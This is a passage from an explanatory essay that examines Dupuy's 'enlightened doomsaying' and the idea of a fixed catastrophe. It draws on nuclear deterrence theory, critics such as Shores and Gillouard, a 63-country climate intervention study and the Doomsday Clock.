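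Projected time makes the difficulty worse before it helps, because it has no unrealised possibilities. If retaliation never happens, it was never possible, so a perfectly effective threat is a threat to do something impossible. The reasoning behind the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium, the outcome that players reach after correctly foreseeing it, does not help here. Suppose that an attacker gets 0 for peace, 1 if the victim gives in, and −100 for mutual destruction, and that the victim would rather give in than be destroyed. The players discard mutual destruction because an attacker who foresaw it would not attack. The only remaining result of an attack is surrender, so he attacks. According to the table of contents of Dupuy's book, an appendix leads to a radical reconstruction of game theory, so he may have a different procedure in mind.

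Dupuy avoids the problem with existential deterrence, a doctrine he takes from the strategist Bernard Brodie and the philosopher David Lewis. On this view, the weapons deter by existing, whatever anyone intends or threatens. Lewis wrote that you don't tangle with tigers. Brodie thought deterrence worked well largely because people feared it might fail in some great crisis. Dupuy says this doctrine requires a future in which events occur necessarily. The war is then part of the future as an accident, and nobody needs to believe that a sane leader would choose it.

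Lewis's tiger can deter without a fixed future, though. Suppose a leader would gain 1 by attacking and lose 1,000 if the attack got out of control. A chance of escalation of just over one in a thousand is enough to stop him. Panic, a broken chain of command or a misread radar screen could cause the escalation, so the other side's leader doesn't have to be willing to commit suicide. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling described such threats as leaving something to chance.

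This account also distinguishes two probabilities that Dupuy conflates in his ε: the chance that an attack would lead to annihilation and the chance that deterrence will fail. The first can be high while the second is zero. People stay off a live railway line because they think it would kill them. They can keep thinking so at a station where nobody has ever touched it, because they have evidence from elsewhere about what electricity does. There is much less evidence about nuclear escalation, but there is some. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, thought the world had come within inches of the apocalypse twenty or thirty times. Leaders can learn from near misses to fear an accident, even if one never happens.

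Dupuy needs the accident to be actual mainly because his projected time has no unrealised possibilities. In occurring time, a war that never happens can still be possible, and that can be enough to frighten people. He is right that a threat of deliberate retaliation is hard to believe, but the remedy is to fear accidents, which both views of time allow.

His version also has a troubling moral consequence, which he accepts. He argues that if the potential and the actual coincide, a state that has the means to kill a billion people has "as it were" already killed them, so merely possessing nuclear weapons is an abomination. This argument considers only half of the superposition. If the future also contains the state in which nobody fires, it is just as true that the weapons have killed no one.

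A letter to Inference (2018) complained that Dupuy, like the strategists, leaves us stuck with the danger for ever. That is correct if deterrence needs an ε above zero, but only while the weapons exist. Without them, people could expect no nuclear war, do nothing to prevent one, and be right. In the model, *f*(0) would be 0, so zero would be a fixed point.

### When the catastrophe is a fixed point

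Dupuy concedes that a catastrophe cannot be the fixed point, but this assumes that people who expect it will act to prevent it. In nuclear strategy, they may instead cause it. If each side is certain that the other will attack, each has a reason to strike first, and the war happens because both expected it. In the model, this means *f*(1) = 1, so certain war is a fixed point. The prophecy fulfils itself, like a rumour that empties the petrol stations.

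Strategists call such a first strike pre-emption. Dupuy describes it as retaliation in advance, because the attacker acts as if the enemy had already struck. In the 2024 talk, he recalled that Vladimir Putin had suggested in December 2022 that Russia might copy the American version of this doctrine. Dupuy also reports that Russia will treat any ballistic missile approaching its territory as nuclear, since nobody can tell what a missile carries until it lands.

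Dupuy also argues that nobody can predict the date of a financial crash, because the prediction defeats itself. If traders learn that a bubble will burst in June, they sell today and it bursts today. But a prediction that the market will crash today may well come true if enough traders believe it.

These cases create a problem for his advice. In the 2024 talk, he said that when the stakes are enormous, we should treat what is possible as destined to become real, to have a chance of preventing it. He means this as a reason to do everything to avoid war, and he considers pre-emption very risky. But a general who is convinced that war is coming may think that starting it is the safest course. Whether the prophecy averts the war or causes it depends on what frightened people can do, and believing that the future is fixed does not help them choose among those actions.

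### Shores's two reconstructions

In *Diabolical Diagramming*, Shores tries to work out how Dupuy's catastrophe can be both real and avoidable, and offers two versions of the idea.

In the simpler version, the catastrophe will certainly happen, but its date is not fixed. People can keep putting it off, but it comes closer as soon as they relax. The prophecy stays true even while they put it off. Shores quotes Dupuy as saying that if we do not tempt fate, it may forget about us for a very long time, "but not forever".

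Whether a catastrophe can be inevitable and still worth postponing depends on how long people can postpone it. If they face a 1% risk every year, they have about a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries. The catastrophe is then practically certain in the long run, and postponing it is still worthwhile. But if they halve the risk every year, starting from 1%, the total risk over all future years is only about 2%, so the catastrophe is not inevitable. In his 2023 introduction, Dupuy goes further and says we may be able to postpone it for ever. If people postpone it every year, it never happens, and in projected time an event that never happens is impossible.

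According to Shores, Dupuy has two objections to this version. The first is that it would be inconsistent to fix the catastrophe in the future and then bypass it. The second, from *Nuclear Deterrence and the Metaphysics of Time* (2018), is that people might do nothing if they thought the catastrophe would come anyway.

Shores's fuller version therefore fixes a moment, *t*₃, after the catastrophe. At the present moment, *t*₁, the prophet says that the catastrophe will necessarily have taken place by *t*₃, at some unspecified time in between. Anders's Noah does something similar when he says that the day after tomorrow the flood will be something that has been. If *t*₃ arrives without a catastrophe, the statement becomes false. But it was true when the prophet made it, because Dupuy lets the truth of statements about necessity and possibility depend on when someone makes them.

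An annulled marriage works in a similar way. The couple are married until the annulment, and afterwards, legally, they never were. This is consistent only because marriage is a legal status that a court can revise retrospectively. It is harder to see what would have made a prophecy of flood true at *t*₁ if no flood came. The obvious candidate is that the river was going to flood unless someone raised the dyke, but that is the conditional warning of occurring time. The fuller version also leaves the loop open, since the carpenter makes Noah's prophecy false in the end.

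Shores raises questions that Dupuy leaves open. If *t*₃ arrives without a catastrophe, do people start a new loop with a new catastrophe? If they keep doing so, their old forecasts and the actual events will together form something very like a branching tree. If the date of the fixed point is indeterminate, the simpler version seems to work just as well.

Dupuy's most serious question is how the present can cause a future that would have been the same anyway. This is odd for ordinary planning, but it is a serious problem for preventing a catastrophe. Suppose a town raises its dyke and stays dry. If the future would have been the same whatever the townspeople did, the town would have stayed dry without the dyke, and they wasted their money. If the town floods, it would have flooded anyway. Nobody can say that the dyke made a difference in either case. Dupuy accepts part of this, since he says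 that prudence in projected time can never take the form of prevention. But he still wants people to act so that the catastrophe does not occur, and the obvious reason to do so is that it will occur if they don't.

Shores also asks why people who fully accept projected time should not choose a good future as their fixed point. A prophet could announce that the townspeople will raise the dyke and stay dry, and if they did so because they believed her, the loop would close without an accident. This is the most natural use of projected time, and the French planners used it this way. But the townspeople would need a motive for the work, and fear of the flood could motivate them only if they thought the town would flood without a higher dyke.

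### Useful rather than true

Dupuy can answer some of this by repeating that a metaphysics must be consistent and useful but need not be true. He then does not have to show that the future is fixed, but he still has to explain what makes an action worthwhile, because a theory meant to guide action is not much use without that explanation.

His comparison with geometry is also less helpful here than it looks. A flat map can guide a navigator who knows that the earth is round, but projected time is supposed to help by making people believe in the catastrophe. Someone who adopts it only because it is useful knows that she has chosen to regard the catastrophe as fixed, so it may not frighten her much. It could still affect what she does, just as some people catch more trains by setting their watches five minutes fast, even though they know they have done so.

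## Does treating a catastrophe as certain make people prevent it?

People who set their watches fast already want to catch the train. Dupuy thinks people facing a catastrophe have a more basic problem, which is that they know about it but don't believe in it. "We do not believe what we know," he wrote in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé*, in a passage quoted in Defilippi's (2021) essay on the Doomsday Clock, *L'Horloge de la fin du monde*.

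His main example is global warming. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy objects to the precautionary principle because it is based on the idea that people fail to act because they know too little. Scientists had by then been warning about climate change for more than a quarter of a century. Their forecasts of warming by the end of this century ranged from two to six degrees Celsius, but half of that uncertainty was about what people would do to limit emissions. Dupuy finds it absurd to suppose that people do nothing because they can't predict how they will react to the forecast. If he is right, more research could narrow the range without making anyone more willing to act.

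He also cites Primo Levi, the Italian writer who survived Auschwitz. Levi wondered why many European Jews refused to believe in the extermination even on the railway platform at Auschwitz-Birkenau, and quoted an old German adage, "Things whose existence is not morally possible cannot exist." This is a powerful example of disbelief, but it isn't evidence that belief leads to prevention, because the people on the platform could no longer prevent anything.

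Some experimental evidence supports the claim that information is not enough. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, which compares many ways of encouraging people to act, found that telling them about their own carbon footprint did not change their behaviour. But people may also fail to act on things they fully believe. Defilippi points out that giving up fossil fuels takes time, money and cooperation between many parties. For example, a commuter with no bus to take will keep driving even if she vividly imagines the floods.

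### Noah's mourning clothes

Dupuy uses Anders's parable of Noah to illustrate how people come to believe in a coming catastrophe. After the townspeople ignored his warnings, Noah dressed in mourning and behaved as though they had already died, which gave them no new information about the flood. He told them that nobody would be left afterward to remember the dead, so he had come "to mourn tomorrow's dead today". Then he went home, took off the sackcloth, washed the ashes from his face and went to his workshop.

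The parable suggests that people may act on a loss they have begun to feel when they would not act on one they had only heard about. But other things besides the mourning bring Noah help. The second volunteer, a roofer, says it is raining over the mountains, which is ordinary evidence of a flood. Noah also has a plan, so anyone who believes him knows what to do. And he breaks the rule about who may wear mourning, which probably helps shock his audience but would not shock them again the next year.

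Jonas had also recommended treating a possible apocalypse as certain when making decisions. Gillouard (2020) explains in *L'éthique en temps de catastrophe* that Jonas meant this as a duty for people who already accept an obligation to future generations. Dupuy, by contrast, thought certainty would produce the feeling of responsibility itself, which nobody can have about a catastrophe they don't find credible. Gillouard doubts this, arguing that the prospect of catastrophe moves only people who already recognise a duty to protect those in danger. Noah's warning could move the carpenter without such a duty, because the carpenter's own life was at risk.

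### From belief to political action

Benoît Pelopidas, a French political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, objects that Dupuy doesn't explain how belief would lead to political action. According to *Diabolical Diagramming*, Pelopidas thinks that people who notice how hard the doctrine is to put into practice may do nothing, hoping for good luck and expecting solutions to turn up in time. Dupuy admits that enlightened doomsaying "is not a blueprint for political action". But he defends projected time on the ground that it is useful, so he needs to address how people would use it.

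Gillouard adds that the doctrine suits some dangers better than others. A single accident or error could start a nuclear war, and people can stay alert to prevent it. Global warming results from many everyday activities, so there is no single mistake to put off.

Shores raises a different practical difficulty. Dupuy says that people coordinate their behaviour through a shared conception of the future. Massé's planners could rely on such a conception because the firms wanted the growth. But companies that profit from fossil fuels would lose money if everyone acted to prevent a climate catastrophe, so Shores doubts that they would adopt a conception of the future that works against them. Other people may lose heart when they see how powerful the opposition is.

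Shores retells a story by the writer Douglas Rushkoff, who went to speak to five wealthy men about the future of technology. One of them was building an underground bunker, and the group spent an hour discussing how to control their guards once society had collapsed and money was worthless. Shores uses the story to show that some powerful people would rather escape a catastrophe than prevent it. The story also counts against Dupuy's diagnosis, because these men took the catastrophe seriously enough to plan for it in detail, but their plans were for protecting themselves.

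As an alternative, Shores turns to the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze (1925–1995). On this view, the present is a struggle between forces that pull towards different futures, like a sea battle that either fleet could still win. Deleuze also wrote about the painter Francis Bacon, who would throw paint at an unfinished picture and then rework the rest of the canvas around the accident. Shores suggests that activists could similarly disrupt the fossil fuel industry at a well-chosen point and let the disruption spread. He mentions the protest movement Extinction Rebellion's advice on blocking a road so that the delayed travellers want to join in.

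This alternative keeps the branching future that Dupuy blames for complacency. Shores replies that a branching future affects people differently when they think they are losing. Someone who believes that the fossil fuel industry has almost decided the future needs to hear that the outcome is still open. That is plausible, and it suggests that no single picture of time will motivate everybody. But Shores doesn't specify what kinds of disruption would spread in this way, so Pelopidas could make much the same objection to him.

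### The dispute with the collapsologists

The French-language writers Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens call their study of the coming end of industrial civilisation "collapsology". In *Comment tout peut s'effondrer* (2015), they define collapse as a process after which most people can no longer get basic goods such as water, food and energy at a reasonable cost from services regulated by law. They write that collapse is certain and therefore not tragic, because saying so makes it possible to avoid catastrophic consequences. The former French environment minister Yves Cochet gave dates, calling collapse possible from 2020, probable in 2025 and certain by about 2030.

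Dupuy accuses Servigne and Stevens of closing off the future by presenting the catastrophe as a certainty guaranteed by scientific data and models, as Declerck and Macraigne (2025) explain in *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time*. He agrees that people must see it as inevitable to take it seriously. But he thinks complete certainty would paralyse them, so he wants the catastrophe to remain partly indeterminate, and in his own theory the accident keeps it so.

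Declerck and Macraigne argue that the quarrel between Dupuy and Servigne and Stevens is largely unfounded. They think it rests on a misunderstanding, present both in how Servigne and Stevens use Dupuy's ideas and in how he rejects theirs. To replace both accounts, they draw on the French philosopher Gaston Berger's distinction between events and situations.

The two sides do seem to want people to do different things. Servigne and Stevens treat the collapse as fixed and its worst consequences as avoidable, whereas Dupuy wants to prevent the catastrophe itself. Anders's parable therefore fits the collapsologists better than Dupuy, since the carpenter treats the flood the way they treat the collapse.

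Certainty does not obviously paralyse people, either. Gillouard cites the French philosopher Simone Weil, who predicted in 1934 that the social machine would collapse, perhaps in decades and perhaps in centuries, and who kept working against oppression until she died. The psychoanalyst Pierre-Henri Castel imagines people who are sure that humanity will end in less time than has passed since Columbus. He expects some of the rich to enjoy themselves at everyone else's expense, and other people to fight them. Gillouard replies that the others might just as well give up, or grab what they can too. Gillouard also worries that people who expect an imminent collapse will prepare their own families and small communities for it and neglect those whom environmental destruction is already harming.

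### An experiment in 63 countries

How people react to frightening forecasts is partly a question for psychologists. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations* instead. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine climate policies on scales from 0 to 100, and said whether they would share a fact about food and emissions on social media. Finally, they could plant up to eight real trees. For each tree, they had to complete the tedious task of searching a page of sixty numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second one.

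A "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change increased willingness to share the fact by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. But people who initially had low to moderate belief in climate change supported climate policies less after reading it, and readers planted fewer trees than the control group.

Another intervention asked participants to think of a child under five and write a letter for that child to read in about 2055, describing what they had done to leave a habitable planet. This raised support for climate policies by 2.6 points, the largest gain on that measure, and the effect held for almost everyone from sceptics to firm believers. It also reduced tree planting. The gain in policy support counts against Dupuy's claim that people will never take a genuinely personal interest in the welfare of future generations, although it may have helped that the child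 was already alive. The letter is also much more cheerful than Noah's speech. Its reader has grown up and started a family, and its writer hopes to be remembered for helping to make that possible.

No intervention raised belief by more than 2.3 points, so neither the doom message nor the letter can have raised it much. The intervention that raised belief most described recent disasters in the participants' own region and asked them to imagine the effects of climate change on their friends and family as if they were happening today. Of the eleven interventions, this is the closest to mourning tomorrow's dead today, and it reduced tree planting too.

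The interventions that reduced tree planting were also the longest, so participants may have planted fewer trees partly because they wanted to finish the survey. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the interventions' length, five interventions increased planting, but the doom message and the letter were not among them. The researchers also suggest that dwelling on the consequences of climate change may make planting a few trees seem futile.

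*Emotional reactions to climate change predict climate-friendly outcomes in 63 countries*, a follow-up analysis, is more favourable to fear. The 5,167 participants who read the doom message felt more anger, anxiety, depression, fear and guilt afterwards, and stronger negative emotions predicted better results on all four measures, including tree planting. But this is a correlation within one group, and people who already cared about the climate may have been both more upset by the message and more willing to plant trees. The comparison with the control group is better evidence of the message's effect.

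None of this tests the effect of believing that the future is fixed. The experiment used gloomy messages and imagined futures, and even the intervention most like Dupuy's loop left the outcome open. Participants were asked to write to themselves from 2030, when it would be clear, according to the instructions, whether the world could still keep warming below 2°C. To test Dupuy's claim, researchers would have to give two groups the same description of a disaster, tell one group that it will happen and the other that it may, and compare what they do.

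They would also need a way to measure belief. Average belief in climate change was already 85.7 out of 100 without any intervention. Dupuy could say that these people know about the danger but don't yet believe in it. But if he counts people as believers only when they act, it is true by definition that believers act, and his theory doesn't explain how to motivate people.

### The Doomsday Clock

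Defilippi argues that the Doomsday Clock is a successful example of enlightened doomsaying. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded by scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs, has published the Clock since 1947. Midnight stands for the end of civilisation. The artist Martyl Langsdorf first set the Clock at seven minutes to midnight because that looked right to her, but the magazine's experts now set it after reviewing the state of the world. In January 2026 they moved it to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026). They cited the threats of nuclear war, climate change, the misuse of biotechnology and the growing use of artificial intelligence without adequate controls (PBS, *'Doomsday Clock' ticks closer to midnight amid threats from AI, climate change*, 2026).

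Defilippi thinks the Clock helps people to believe what they know, because it turns complicated facts about warheads and emissions into an image they respond to emotionally. It uses fear to encourage reason, as Eugene Rabinowitch, who co-founded the magazine, hoped to do when he wanted to "frighten men into rationality". The countdown also encourages people to look at the present from the standpoint of the end, as Noah did.

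But the Clock's hands can also move backwards. In 1991, after the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to reduce their strategic weapons, the Bulletin moved the hands to seventeen minutes to midnight, and one of its recent slogans is "Turn Back the Clock". Defilippi says this protects people from fatalism. It also makes the Clock a poor example of projected time, because the Clock shows a danger that grows or shrinks depending on what people do, which fits occurring time.

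Defilippi calls the Clock successful because it has kept up with new threats and combines reason with emotion, and says that its cultural influence still needs study. This doesn't show that the Clock has made anyone safer. The treaty moved the Clock in 1991, but it would take other evidence to show that the Clock had helped to bring about the treaty. In a passage of the 2026 statement quoted by JST, Japan's science and technology agency, the Clock's keepers complain that far too many leaders have grown "complacent and indifferent". Those leaders might have been worse without the Clock, but after nearly eighty years its keepers still seem to be warning people who don't listen, as Noah was before he put on the sackcloth. Defilippi also fears that governments that did listen might use the countdown to justify sacrificing individual freedoms for the survival of humanity.
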